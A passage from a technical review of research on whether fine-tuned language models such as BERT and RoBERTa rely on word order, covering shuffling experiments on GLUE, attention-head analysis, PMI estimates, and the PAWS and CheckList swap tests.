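on random shuffles of such a mixture. That is below one expert and above the other. It is a rough comparison, because the shuffles that RoBERTa labelled correctly may also have been easier for people. Both experts did better on the pairs that RoBERTa had originally got right (65% against 52% for one, 41% against 35% for the other), so they may well have relied on some of the same clues.

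### Sentiment words and matching words

Pham's team looked for these clues in SST-2 and QNLI, the two tasks where shuffling changed the fewest predictions. They used LIME, which repeatedly deletes random words from an input and scores each word by how much the model's confidence drops without it.

For SST-2, they took the reviews that RoBERTa labelled correctly in all five shuffled versions, about 65% of the development set, and looked up each review's highest-scoring word in a dictionary of positive and negative words. If that word was positive, the review was always positive, and if it was negative, the review was negative 94.4% of the time. They concluded that a single word was enough to predict the label of at least 60% of the development set.

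That estimate goes somewhat beyond the evidence, since the dictionary contained only 57% of the top words. The team therefore checked the rule directly on about 0.57 × 65% = 37% of the development set, and the 60% estimate depends on the remaining words behaving the same way. LIME also chose each word by its effect on a model that had the whole review as input. Without LIME to pick the decisive word, the rule would do worse, for instance on a review with one word of praise and one of blame.

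In QNLI, a model must decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. One question asks how long Phillips managed the Apollo missions. When it was shuffled to "Apollo the Phillips How missions long did manage?", RoBERTa still recognised the sentence with the answer, which contains "Phillips managed Apollo". Matching words between the question and the sentence would be enough for this.

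Pham's team looked for the matching inside the model. RoBERTa-base has 144 attention heads, which are separate attention operations, with 12 running in parallel in each of its 12 layers. For each of 5,000 QNLI examples, the researchers found the head that gave the most weight to pairs of similar words across the question and the answer sentence. In about 58% of the examples, that head's three strongest pairs consisted of identical or nearly identical words, such as "manage" and "managed". Fifteen heads appeared in this role, and three heads in the first three layers accounted for 87% of the cases. The same three also accounted for most of the matching in models fine-tuned for QQP (76%), RTE (89%) and MRPC (83%), probably because all four models started from the same pretrained RoBERTa.

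The team then tested whether these heads mattered by setting the attention weights of all fifteen to zero. Accuracy fell from 100% to 75.5% on the 5,000 examples that the intact model had got right. Zeroing fifteen random heads only lowered it to 97.0%. Guessing gives 50%, so zeroing the matching heads removed about half of RoBERTa's margin over chance.

The damage was uneven. Without the matching heads, RoBERTa still got 91.1% of a random sample of positive examples right, but only 77.9% of a sample that was half positive and half negative. If the positive halves were alike, accuracy on the negative examples was

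2 × 77.9 − 91.1 ≈ 65%

So the heads mattered most for recognising that a sentence does *not* contain the answer. The researchers ran this test on questions in their original order, and it shows that RoBERTa relies on word matching in ordinary text. That makes word matching a good candidate for the cue that survives shuffling, but the test does not measure how many of the unchanged answers come from it.

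Results from Gupta's CopySort operation point to the same cue in other tasks. CopySort replaces the hypothesis with the premise's words in alphabetical order. RoBERTa predicted "entailment" for 90.5% of the resulting MNLI pairs, and labeled 93.5% of the corresponding QQP pairs and 96.8% of the MRPC pairs as paraphrases. But every sentence entails itself, so a reader who unscrambled the hypothesis would also answer "entailment". CopySort alone therefore cannot distinguish word matching from successful reconstruction.

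Pham's group also compared the LIME scores of words before and after shuffling. The average size of a word's score fell by 0.036 in CoLA and 0.019 in RTE, but by only about 0.008 in the other four tasks, where each word contributed nearly as much to the label after shuffling as before. They sampled only examples that kept the correct label through five shuffles, so the finding describes the examples that were easiest to solve by keywords.

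### Training on shuffled words

These cues exist because of how the tasks are made. If researchers shuffle the training data as well, the model cannot learn to use word order for the task, so its test accuracy is an estimate of how far the words alone determine the labels.

Hessel and Schofield (2021), in *How effective is BERT without word ordering?*, did this for GLUE. They converted the text to lower case, removed punctuation and shuffled the words, reshuffling the training data for each pass. They compared the results with a bag-of-words classifier that averages fixed word vectors (GloVe). The table gives accuracy on GLUE's test sets, except for CoLA, which uses a correlation coefficient where 0 is chance level and 100 is perfect.

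| Task | BERT, normal order | BERT, shuffled | RoBERTa, normal order | RoBERTa, shuffled | Averaged word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 89.1 | 87.5 | 88.8 | 87.5 | 79.1 |
| MNLI (matched) | 84.2 | 79.8 | 87.3 | 81.1 | 56.0 |
| QNLI | 90.6 | 86.2 | 92.9 | 86.8 | 72.1 |
| SST-2 | 92.6 | 86.7 | 95.8 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| MRPC | 82.8 | 75.2 | 86.6 | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| RTE | 68.4 | 60.4 | 69.9 | 58.8 | 54.1 |
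| CoLA | 50.7 | 14.3 | 58.8 | 10.4 | 0.0 |

Shuffling lowered RoBERTa's score by 10.3 points on SST-2 and 11.1 on RTE, so Hessel and Schofield's statement that the loss never exceeds 10 points outside CoLA is true of BERT but not of RoBERTa. The loss on RTE is also larger than it looks. Guessing gives about 50% there, and BERT's margin over guessing shrank from about 18 points to about 10. Some of the losses may come from the missing punctuation and capital letters.

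On MNLI, the shuffled BERT model scored nearly 24 points higher than the averaged word vectors, although both received the same words without their order. Pretraining evidently helps a model work out how words relate to each other even when it cannot rely on their positions.

Hessel and Schofield also tested BERT on GLUE's small diagnostic set of NLI pairs, which is sorted by linguistic phenomenon, using the same correlation measure as for CoLA. When BERT had only shuffled words, its score on double negation ("I have never seen a hummingbird not flying") fell from 31.7 to −4.3, and its score on quantifiers such as "all" and "some" fell from 61.8 to 46.1. The score on the order of events in time fell from 8.0 to −8.6, but the ordinary model was already close to chance there. The score on predicate-argument structure, which covers the role each participant plays, hardly changed (39.2 and 39.1),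 although one might have expected the largest loss there.

The two researchers ran the experiment because copyright and privacy rules sometimes allow word counts to be published but not texts. On a test of offensive posts in social media, BERT scored 84.1 with full sentences and 83.4 with shuffled words. On medical transcripts averaging 578 tokens, BERT did better with shuffled words (34.3%) than with full sentences (30.1%), and the averaged word vectors did better than both.

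Gupta's group instead trained on shuffled data and tested on intact data. Their RoBERTa model reached 92.0% on SST-2, against 94.0% for a normally trained model. On MNLI, it reached about 97% of the normal model's accuracy. They concluded that the models use the wrong kind of evidence, but the same result would follow if most of the labels do not depend on word order. These models had all seen ordered text in pretraining, but *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* found high accuracy on many tasks even after pretraining on shuffled sentences.

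### Measuring how much the words reveal

The experiments with shuffled training data give one number for each task. Chen and colleagues wanted a measure for single sentences, so they could test whether a model's answer stays the same after shuffling when the original order is easy to recover.

They started from mutual information, the average amount that one variable reveals about another. Here S is a sentence and T is a random scramble of it:

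I(S;T) = E[ log ( p(s|t) / p(s) ) ]

In this formula p(s) is the probability of the sentence, and p(s|t) is its probability given the scramble. Nobody knows the true p(s|t), so they replaced it with the output of a model, q(s|t), trained to put scrambled sentences back in order. The formula then splits into two parts:

I(S;T) = E[ log ( q(s|t) / p(s) ) ] + E[ KL( p(s|t) ‖ q(s|t) ) ]

The KL term measures how far q is from the truth and is never negative, so the first part is a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better reordering model brings it closer. For a single sentence and scramble, the estimate is the pointwise mutual information

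PMI(s;t) = log₂ ( q(s|t) / p(s) )

The reordering model was T5, a pretrained network that turns one text into another. The researchers trained it on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences with six scrambles of each, and used the ordinary T5 for p(s). As a check, they generated 1,000 sentences such as "Sam throws the rock", where the words alone show who or what is acting, and 1,000 such as "Sam beats John", where they do not. T5 restored the order with an accuracy of 0.948 on the first set and 0.506 on the second, which is about chance for a choice between two possible subjects.

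Chen's group then shuffled inputs from seven two-way tasks, keeping only the examples that RoBERTa got right in their original order. They fitted a regression that used a sentence's average PMI and length to predict whether RoBERTa's label would stay the same after shuffling. The label was more likely to stay the same when PMI was high, with an estimated effect of 1.87 (interval −0.09 to 3.67). They call the effect significant, but the interval just includes zero, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

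The relationship between PMI and consistency varied considerably by task. On SST-2, RoBERTa almost always kept its label, regardless of PMI. On RTE, its consistency was near chance for sentences with low PMI. BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) and COPA (choosing the more plausible cause or effect of an event) had the steepest curves. However, the COPA and RTE validation sets have only 100 and 277 examples, so the curves for those tasks are uncertain.

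There is also a problem with what PMI measures. A random scramble reveals which words a sentence contains and nothing more. The true p(s|t) is therefore p(s) divided by the total probability of all the sentences that one can make from the same words, and p(s) cancels out of the ratio:

log₂ ( p(s|t) / p(s) ) = − log₂ Σ p(s′)

The sum runs over every arrangement s′ of the words. As an invented example, suppose that "Sam throws the rock" has a probability of 2⁻³⁰, that "Sam beats John" and "John beats Sam" each have a probability of 2⁻³¹, and that all other orders of these words have practically none. Both sums are 2⁻³⁰, so the exact PMI is 30 bits in both cases. Yet a reader can recover "Sam throws the rock" from its shuffled words with near certainty and has only an even chance of recovering "Sam beats John", because p(s|t) measures recoverability, while exact PMI measures how unusual the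 collection of words is.

Exact PMI can't be negative either, because the sum can't exceed one. The negative estimates that Chen and colleagues found for many sentences must therefore come from errors in the two models, not from the existence of better orders, as they concluded. T5, for example, had seen mostly statements in Wikipedia, and it turned "why were the Viking raids so successful?" into "the Viking raids were successful why so?" A very low estimate does indicate that T5 failed to recover the sentence, so the difference between low and high values still partly reflects recoverability. But it also depends on how common the words are and how well T5 handles questions.

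### Guessing who did what from the words alone

People can also recover much of a sentence's meaning without word order. Mahowald and colleagues took verbs with their subjects and objects from real English text, removed any grammatical marking, and showed people the verb followed by the two nouns in random order, as in "chewed bone dog". Across four versions of the experiment, with 329 sets of responses, people correctly identified which noun was doing the action 88% to 90% of the time. Russian speakers got 86.7% right in a similar experiment without case endings.

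These experiments left out clauses with pronouns, which made up 85% of the original English sample. Because pronouns often show case, they identified the subject and object in 66% of a sample of 169 such clauses. Including clauses with pronouns, the researchers estimated that word order is redundant for identifying the subject in about 95% of English clauses with a subject and an object.

Both figures include lucky guesses. Suppose that the words settle the roles in a share d of clauses, and that people choose at random in the rest. Then 89% accuracy means

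d + (1 − d) / 2 = 0.89, so d = 0.78

On this assumption, word order matters in 22% of the clauses with two full nouns, twice the 11% that people got wrong. The results for single clauses are consistent with this. In the first version, at least 90% of participants chose the right noun for about 71% of the clauses, but 80% or fewer did for about a fifth of them.

People did best when a person or animal acted on a thing ("guys cooked food") and worst when a thing acted on a person. Clauses with two people were harder than clauses with two things, because they often still make sense when the people are swapped, as in "Petrarch meets Laura". Word order would therefore matter more often in a dataset with many sentences about people dealing with each other than in one with many descriptions of objects.

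Mahowald's team trained small neural networks on fixed word vectors to pick the subject from the same kind of three-word input, and the networks did about as well as the people. Their median accuracy was 87% across 30 languages, and they scored between 82% and 91% on three English corpora. The networks had no access to word order, but the researchers could not remove case endings from the input, so the median partly reflects case marking. In languages without case marking, where the test depends more on word meanings alone, the average accuracy was 82%.

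Mahowald and colleagues suggested that their result may explain why language models do well on scrambled text, and predicted that such models would fail on sentences where order is crucial. However, their participants knew which word was the verb and had to choose between just two nouns. A reader of a scrambled fifteen-word sentence must also work out which adjective belongs to which noun and what "not" applies to. Perhaps this is why Sinha's two experts did so much worse on scrambled NLI pairs than Mahowald's participants did on three words.

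### Evidence from newer models

The models in these tests are old, and most of the work from 2026 measures something other than the labels that fine-tuned classifiers predict. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* averaged BERT's word vectors for each text. The average had a cosine similarity of 0.89 to the original (1 means the same direction) after eight-word blocks were shuffled, and 0.72 after single words were shuffled. RoBERTa's averages changed less. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared different language models' internal representations of the same sentences. The similarity between models was 0.47 for intact sentences, 0.44 if one model received a paraphrase, and 0.22 if one received scrambled words. Scrambling made almost no difference in the first layer and more in the middle layers. Similarly,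 Hessel and Schofield found in 2021 that BERT's and RoBERTa's vectors and attention patterns for scrambled sentences resembled those for the originals in every layer, but less so in the later ones.

Current reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can also get answers from scrambled text. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports that on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, models given reasoning text with its words shuffled still answered 62% to 90% of the problems correctly, but at most 3% when random words replaced the originals. The model OLMo did about equally well before and after instruction training (79% and 78% with shuffled lines), so the ability seems to come from pretraining. As with SST-2, the shuffled text probably still contains what the model needs, since a worked solution usually states its result.

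By contrast, shuffling sharply reduces accuracy at filling in a hidden word. Feldman and colleagues tested the multilingual models mBERT and XLM-R on about 300 sentences per language. In English, a full shuffle reduced mBERT's accuracy from 21.9% to 1.6% and XLM-R's from 30.3% to 0.6%. Across the five languages tested, the models lost between 91% and 98% of their original accuracy, and the correct word was rarely among the top five candidates. The models were not fine-tuned, and Feldman's group caution that the results may not predict how fine-tuned models behave. The tasks also differ, because restoring the exact word depends on what kind of word fits in that position, while a sentiment classifier needs only to detect "thrilling" somewhere in the review.

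## When moving words changes the meaning or the correct label

The claim that fine-tuned models ignore word order usually rests on three premises:

1. Rearranging the words produces an input that no longer supports the original label.
2. A reader who uses word order would therefore give a different answer.
3. The model gives the same answer as before.

Shuffling tests provide good evidence that models often keep their answers when words are reordered. But the tests mostly rest on the assumption that the old label no longer fits and that a careful reader would notice.

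### Checking the premises

RoBERTa changed its label for about 12% of the Quora pairs after a 1-gram shuffle, while a bag-of-words model would have changed none. Unchanged labels can therefore show, at most, that a model ignored word order on particular examples.

Sinha and colleagues argue that a scrambled sentence has no truth conditions. This is persuasive for logical entailment, but NLI labels follow a looser standard, and a reader can often guess the original sentence. In an RTE example, Pham and colleagues shuffle the words of the hypothesis "About 33.5 million people live in Tokyo", and it is hard to see what else the shuffled words could mean.

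Some rearrangements are themselves sentences. When Chen and colleagues used T5 to restore scrambled sentences, it turned "Germany is the powerhouse of the EU" into "the powerhouse of the EU is Germany", which means the same. It also turned a question about how a Trump presidency in the US would affect India into one about how a Trump presidency in India would affect the US. One of Pham's shuffles turned "Medea denied poisoning the phoenix" into "poisoning the phoenix denied Medea", which is odd but arguably grammatical. RoBERTa gave it a 0.53 probability of being acceptable.

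Sinha's team cite the sentence superiority effect, in which people recognise and recall words more easily in a normal sentence than in a scrambled one. The effect shows that scrambled text is harder to read, but not that people would label it differently. Chen's group cite experiments in which readers overlooked some word-order errors, including those in "You that read wrong again!" Pham's group cite evidence that people disregard word order when one interpretation is much more plausible than the other. Mahowald's participants named the right agent about 89% of the time from unordered words, so seeing the order would often not have changed their answer.

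Whether the premises hold therefore depends on the example, and in particular on what the rearrangement does to the correct label.

### Three kinds of move

A move is *label-preserving* if the original label is still correct afterwards, *label-changing* if a different label becomes correct, and *label-destroying* if no label is correct because the result has no clear meaning.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses two of these categories in CheckList, a method for testing language models on simple cases. Its invariance tests make label-preserving changes and check that the answer stays the same, and its directional tests make changes whose effect on the answer is known in advance. CheckList has no category for label-destroying changes, because they leave no correct behaviour to check for.

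An unchanged answer means something different in each case:

| Move | Example | Unchanged answer |
|---|---|---|
| Label-preserving | "Is Nicole related to Heather?" becomes "Is Heather related to Nicole?" | Correct, whether or not the model uses order |
| Label-changing | "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" becomes "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" | Wrong, and evidence that the model did not use order here |
| Label-destroying | "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" becomes "Ethan is hurting Sean is?" with a word repeated or lost, or any similar jumble | Neither right nor wrong without a rule for handling nonsense |

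A jumble that uses exactly the same words, such as "Hurting is Ethan Sean?", also belongs in the last row.

A changed answer is also ambiguous. If the move is label-preserving, a changed answer is a mistake. BERT and RoBERTa sometimes make this mistake when the two questions in a Quora pair are swapped, which doesn't affect whether they are duplicates. Ribeiro's team found that RoBERTa's prediction changed for 2.2% of pairs, counting only cases where the probability also moved by more than 0.1. Chen, Ji and Evans (2020) reported about 4.7% without that condition in *Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic*. If the move is label-destroying, Feldman and colleagues point out that scrambling both removes the word order and makes the text ill-formed, so a changed answer may be a reaction to either. Label-changing moves that turn one well-formed sentence into another avoid this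 problem.

### Ten swaps in one sentence

"The chef chopped the onion" has five words, so there are ten ways to exchange two of them.

| Words exchanged | Result | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| First "the" and second "the" | The chef chopped the onion | Identical sentence |
| "chef" and "onion" | The onion chopped the chef | Roles reversed |
| First "the" and "chef" | Chef the chopped the onion | Broken grammar |
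| First "the" and "chopped" | Chopped chef the the onion | Broken grammar |
| First "the" and "onion" | Onion chef chopped the the | Broken grammar |
| "chef" and "chopped" | The chopped chef the onion | Broken grammar |
| "chef" and second "the" | The the chopped chef onion | Broken grammar |
| "chopped" and second "the" | The chef the chopped onion | Broken grammar |
| "chopped" and "onion" | The chef onion the chopped | Broken grammar |
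| Second "the" and "onion" | The chef chopped onion the | Broken grammar |

Of the ten possible swaps of two words, one leaves the sentence unchanged, one reverses the roles, and eight break the grammar. Unless a program that picks swaps at random checks for identical sentences, it will also count some answers that stayed the same only because the input did.

Full shuffles almost never test the roles. The five words have 5!/2 = 60 distinct arrangements, because "the" occurs twice. Only one of the 59 new arrangements is an ordinary statement with the roles reversed, so a random shuffle produces it less than 2% of the time.

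Swapping only nouns avoids most of the broken grammar, but some swaps still leave the meaning unchanged. In "The chef chopped the onion and garlic", exchanging "onion" and "garlic" keeps the meaning, while exchanging "chef" with either of them makes the onion or garlic do the chopping. A program that picks two of the three nouns at random will swap "onion" and "garlic" a third of the time.

### The task decides which label is correct

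The same rearrangement can be label-preserving in one task and label-changing in another. Suppose that four tasks each use a version of the chef sentence:

| Sentence | Is it acceptable English? | Does it mean the same as the original? | Does "The onion was cut" follow? | Is it about cooking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chef chopped the onion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The onion chopped the chef | Yes | No | No | Yes |
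| The chef the chopped onion | No | No clear answer | No clear answer | Yes |

Reversing who does what to whom in a sentence changes the correct label for paraphrase and inference tasks, but not for grammar or topic tasks. A full shuffle usually breaks the grammar, which changes the correct label in CoLA to "unacceptable" but leaves paraphrase and inference examples without a clear correct label.

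Only pairs originally labeled "duplicate" test whether a model is sensitive to a noun swap. If two questions are not duplicates, swapping two nouns in one of them will almost never make them duplicates, so a model is nearly always right to keep "not duplicate".

### Swapping two nouns in the GLUE tasks

Pham and colleagues also tested their models by swapping only two random nouns in a sentence. The marijuana question became "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" They considered this a harder test than shuffling because the grammar stays correct while the meaning often changes.

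The table shows the percentage of predictions that stayed the same. The last column gives the lowest possible percentage for the positive examples, such as duplicates or entailments. When the classes are the same size, this minimum is 2p − 100, where p is the three-model average.

| Task | Three models | RoBERTa-large | Lowest possible on positive examples (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 97.78 | 98.24 | 95.6 |
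| MRPC | 96.51 | 98.54 | 93.0 |
| QNLI | 94.31 | 95.26 | 88.6 |
| QQP | 86.90 | 87.13 | 73.8 |
| RTE | 85.86 | 82.29 | 71.7 |
| CoLA | 71.75 | 70.80 | 43.5 |

The researchers concluded that the models hardly changed their predictions even though the swapped sentences meant something different. However, they scored the predictions against the original labels and did not report relabelling the swapped sentences, so their figures combine predictions that the models were right to keep with predictions that should have changed.

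For sentiment, a model is usually right to keep its answer after words are moved. Swapping "film" and "performances" in "the film's performances are thrilling" leaves the review positive, because "thrilling" stays in place. A swap can change the correct label when the nouns themselves carry the judgement. "The film's charm outweighed its flaws" is no longer praise if "charm" and "flaws" trade places. A model that keeps its answer near 98% of the time could be right almost every time and still miss all such cases.

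In one QNLI example, RoBERTa wrongly kept its label after two names were swapped. The question "How long did Phillips manage the Apollo missions?" became "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?" The accompanying sentence says that Phillips managed Apollo from January 1964 until the first landing in July 1969, but not how long Apollo managed anything, so a literal reader would label it as not containing the answer. RoBERTa still gave "entailment" a probability of 0.99. The label depends on whether the sentence answers the question as written, though a charitable reader might assume that the person asking had mixed up the names.

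The CoLA result is hard to interpret for a different reason. Swapping nouns can break a sentence's grammar. For example, "Medea denied poisoning the phoenix" becomes "phoenix denied poisoning the Medea", which the models should reject. The 28% of labels that the models changed could therefore be mistakes or correct responses to broken grammar.

Some of the samples are also small. RoBERTa's balanced MRPC set had 202 pairs, so 96.51% retention corresponds to about seven changed labels.

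To interpret results like these, researchers need the correct label for each rearranged example. They can write examples whose labels they know in advance, or ask people to label the rearranged examples.

### Known answers from templates

CheckList takes the first approach. Ribeiro's team fine-tuned RoBERTa on QQP, where it was 91.3% accurate, then tested it on question pairs generated from templates.

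| Pair | Correct label | RoBERTa's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Is Nicole related to Heather?" / "Is Heather related to Nicole?" | Duplicate | 100% |
| "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" / "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" | Not duplicate | 100% |
| "Does Anna love Benjamin?" / "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" | Duplicate | 98.6% |
| "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" / "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?" | Not duplicate | 100% |

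Some feature of the questions other than shared vocabulary must have influenced RoBERTa, although not one that helped. Word matching alone would explain why it labelled the "hurting" questions as duplicates, but a model that did only this would have passed the "related" test, where RoBERTa labelled every pair as different questions. A 100% failure rate is also less informative than it seems, because sentences from the same template are so alike that a model will tend to get them all right or all wrong.

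*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) tests duplicate-question models on questions where the order of the names does not matter, such as "Is Hannah engaged to Isabella?", and on questions where it does, such as "Is Elizabeth beating Adam?"

### PAWS: swapped sentences with human labels

Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) used human labels on a much larger scale in *PAWS* (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling). Its pairs have nearly the same words but often different meanings, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". They noticed that only about 1,000 of QQP's 400,000 pairs have identical words, and that 80% of those are paraphrases. Training on QQP therefore encourages a model to treat identical words as a sign of a duplicate.

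The new pairs came from Quora questions and Wikipedia sentences. A program labelled each word with its part of speech and marked the names of people, places and organisations. It then refilled each position with a word or phrase of the same type from the same sentence, so that a place could only replace a place, and used a language model to find the most natural result. It discarded any result whose log-probability was more than 3.0 below the original's. Only about 3% of the source sentences produced a usable swap. The researchers also removed 99% of the pairs that merely reordered a list, such as "A and B" and "B and A", because there were so many.

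People then checked each new sentence without seeing the original, and accepted it, corrected it or rejected it. Five people judged whether each remaining pair had the same meaning. The results show how often a carefully controlled swap leaves the label alone:

| | Quora | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs judged | 14,325 | 47,290 |
| Still paraphrases | 4,693 (32.8%) | 5,725 (12.1%) |
| No longer paraphrases | 9,632 (67.2%) | 41,565 (87.9%) |

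Individual judgements agreed with the majority 92.0% of the time for Quora and 94.7% for Wikipedia. The experiments used only pairs on which at least four of the five people agreed. One excluded pair consisted of the question of why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music and the same question with the centuries swapped. Three of the five people said the questions differed in meaning, although "different from" is symmetric.

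These labels allow a rough correction of Pham's QQP result. Suppose that 32.8% of duplicate pairs are still duplicates after a noun swap, and that pairs that were not duplicates never become duplicates. On balanced classes, a perfect reader would then keep

(100 + 32.8) / 2 = 66.4%

of its labels. Pham's models kept 86.9%, so they were wrong to keep at least 20 of every 100 labels, and probably right to keep most of the rest. The estimate is approximate because Pham's swaps had no filter for fluency and did not exclude lists, and the two differences may push it in opposite directions.

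### Accuracy before and after training on PAWS

Zhang's team fine-tuned BERT and five other models on QQP and tested them on 677 held-out Quora pairs with swapped words. They then added the 11,988 PAWS training pairs from Quora to the training data and tested the models again. Among the other five, BiLSTM and ESIM read the words in sequence, DecAtt compares words across the two sentences without using their order, and DIIN is a convolutional network that compares words and short phrases.

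| Model | QQP test set | PAWS, trained on QQP | PAWS, trained on QQP and PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 |
| BiLSTM | 86.3 | 34.8 | 57.6 |
| ESIM | 85.3 | 38.9 | 66.5 |
| DecAtt | 87.8 | 33.3 | 67.4 |
| DIIN | 89.2 | 32.8 | 83.8 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 33.5 | 85.0 |

The scores need a baseline other than 50%, because most of the pairs are not paraphrases. The replication by Chen, Ji and Evans makes it possible to work out the proportion. Their bag-of-words model had an accuracy of 28.21% and an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 44.01. A model that answers "paraphrase" every time has an accuracy equal to the share of paraphrases, p, and an F1 of

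2p / (1 + p) = 0.5642 / 1.2821 ≈ 0.440

The match indicates that their bag-of-words model called every pair a paraphrase, and that 28.2% of the pairs are paraphrases. Their BERT model scored 32.94%, so it must also have called most of the pairs paraphrases.

A model that always predicted "not a paraphrase" would score 71.8%. BERT's final 85.0% is 51 points above its earlier score but 13 points above that baseline. ESIM gained about 28 points and DecAtt about 34, but both still score below the baseline after training, and much of their gain could have come from learning to predict "not a paraphrase" more often.

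Zhang's team also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks true paraphrases above other pairs and does not depend on a cut-off. Random ranking would score about 28 here. BERT rose from 35.1 to 83.1 and DecAtt from 26.3 to 51.1, but the bag-of-words model went only from 27.1 to 27.3, so by this measure it learned practically nothing.

BERT's accuracy on ordinary Quora questions stayed at 90.5% after the extra training on PAWS. The same pretrained model learned to use word order once the training data made it useful, which weakens the conclusion that BERT ignores order. Before that training, a BERT classifier fine-tuned on QQP gave wrong answers to well-formed questions. This was a real failure, but it does not show that BERT had no information about word order.

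### What the construction of PAWS may give away

The two methods that produced the Wikipedia part of PAWS leave traces that a model could exploit. Swapping mostly produced non-paraphrases, so Zhang's team added sentences that they had machine-translated into German and back. Of the 26,897 back-translated pairs, 94.9% were paraphrases. Google Research's *Releasing PAWS and PAWS-X* describes back-translation as having "the opposite bias" to swapping. Someone who knew only which method had produced each of these annotated pairs could label

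(41,565 + 25,521) / (47,290 + 26,897) ≈ 90.4%

of them correctly without reading them. The method is often visible, too. A swapped pair has identical words unless an annotator corrected it, while back-translation often replaces a word, as when "formed" becomes "founded".

Zhang's team reduced the problem in the final dataset. They left out about 30,000 swapped pairs with no back-translated counterpart, and added pairs that match a swapped sentence with a back-translation of its original. Most of these added pairs differ in both wording and meaning, so a changed word is no longer a reliable sign of a paraphrase. Identical words are still a strong sign of a non-paraphrase, so the team kept some pairs of identical sentences in the training data. A model trained without them would give identical sentences a low similarity score.

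The simpler models provide some evidence about how far such clues go. On the Wikipedia test set, the bag-of-words model scored 55.8%, the same as always answering "not a paraphrase". This is weak evidence because the model compares the word counts of the two sentences, which makes it almost impossible for it to learn to answer "no" when the words are identical. DecAtt is more informative because it can compare individual words across sentences, and it scored only 57.1%, against 90.4% for BERT. BERT might still use clues that DecAtt misses, such as a slightly unnatural phrase left by a swap. Fine-tuning BERT on PAWS pairs with the words of each sentence in alphabetical order would measure how well it can predict the label from the words alone.

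Results across the two sources suggest that models learn both general and dataset-specific patterns. DIIN had a precision-recall score of 32.4 on the Quora pairs when trained on QQP alone, 58.5 when the training data also included Wikipedia PAWS pairs, and 77.8 when it included Quora PAWS pairs.

A model trained only on PAWS can do badly on other kinds of sentence pairs. In *PARAPHRASUS*, Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024) fine-tuned XLM-R on the Wikipedia pairs from PAWS and tested it on ten datasets. Its error rate was 15.2% on PAWS-X, a version of PAWS in seven languages, but 54.1% on 338 pairs of very similar sentences that the researchers labelled by hand. Always answering "not a paraphrase" would have given a 32% error rate on those pairs. The model also labelled 46.6% of clearly different pairs from the STS dataset as paraphrases.

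This is probably because every PAWS pair shares most of its words, so XLM-R never saw loosely related sentence pairs in fine-tuning. Zhang's BERT model, which had also trained on QQP, did not lose accuracy on ordinary questions. PAWS therefore seems more useful when it is added to ordinary training data than when it replaces that data, and a high score on PAWS alone is weak evidence that a model can recognise paraphrases in general.

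## Word order that survives a shuffle

Most shuffles remove only part of a sentence's word order. Neighbouring words may land side by side again, and a shuffle of whole words leaves the letters inside each word in sequence. Order can also get into a training corpus that researchers believe they have scrambled. A model that gives a shuffled sentence the same label as the original may therefore be using the order that remains.

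### Neighbouring words that stay together

Chance alone preserves some word pairs. Suppose that N different words are put in random order. To count the arrangements in which one word still directly follows its old neighbour, treat the two as a single block, which leaves N − 1 items to arrange. The probability is

(N − 1)! / N! = 1 / N

A sentence of N words has N − 1 pairs of adjacent words. After a random shuffle, on average just under one of these pairs is still adjacent and in its original order, whatever the length. One surviving pair is a fifth of the pairs in a six-word sentence but only a nineteenth of those in a twenty-word sentence.

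Sinha and colleagues tested whether such survivors explain why NLI models still give the correct label to shuffled pairs, which they call accepting a shuffle. They measured the overlap with BLEU-2, a score from machine translation that compares the words and word pairs of two texts. A shuffle keeps every word, so in its standard form the score depends only on p, the share of word pairs that survive:

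BLEU-2 = √p

Models accepted more shuffles when BLEU-2 was higher, but the transformers accepted 66% even in the lowest range, from 0 to 0.15, where guessing would give about a third. At a BLEU-2 of 0.15, 2.25% of adjacent word pairs survive. That is fewer than one pair in 44, so no pair can have survived in a sentence of up to 45 words. Surviving pairs therefore cannot explain most of the acceptance, which fits Gupta's finding that RoBERTa kept 79% of its MNLI labels when no original pair remained.

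Part of the correlation between overlap and acceptance may come from sentence length alone. One surviving pair of adjacent words raises BLEU-2 much more in a short sentence than in a long one, and models were somewhat more likely to accept shuffles of short sentences if they had labelled the intact sentence pair correctly. Sinha's group found more convincing evidence that overlap matters by setting the amount of it directly. They joined 25%, 50% or 75% of a sentence's words into one block and shuffled the block with the remaining words. Acceptance rose steadily with the overlap, so the models seem to use whatever word order a shuffle leaves.

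### Neighbouring parts of speech

Even a shuffle that breaks up every original word pair can place words near the kinds of words they usually appear with. "River" often has a determiner such as "the" nearby, and the shuffle may put it next to a different determiner. Sinha's group suspected that models use such patterns to reconstruct part of the sentence.

To test this, they labelled the training data with 17 parts of speech and recorded which ones usually occur within a few words of each word. For each word of a test sentence, they then compared the k most common parts of speech around it with the k most common ones in training:

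overlap = (number of parts of speech on both lists) / k

As an invented example with k = 4, suppose "river" usually has determiners, prepositions, nouns and adjectives around it. If its neighbours in a shuffled sentence are determiners, prepositions, nouns and verbs, three of the four categories match and the overlap is 0.75. The researchers averaged this overlap over all the words in a sentence, then divided the shuffled sentence's average by the original's. A ratio near 1 means the words' surroundings are about as typical after the shuffle as before it.

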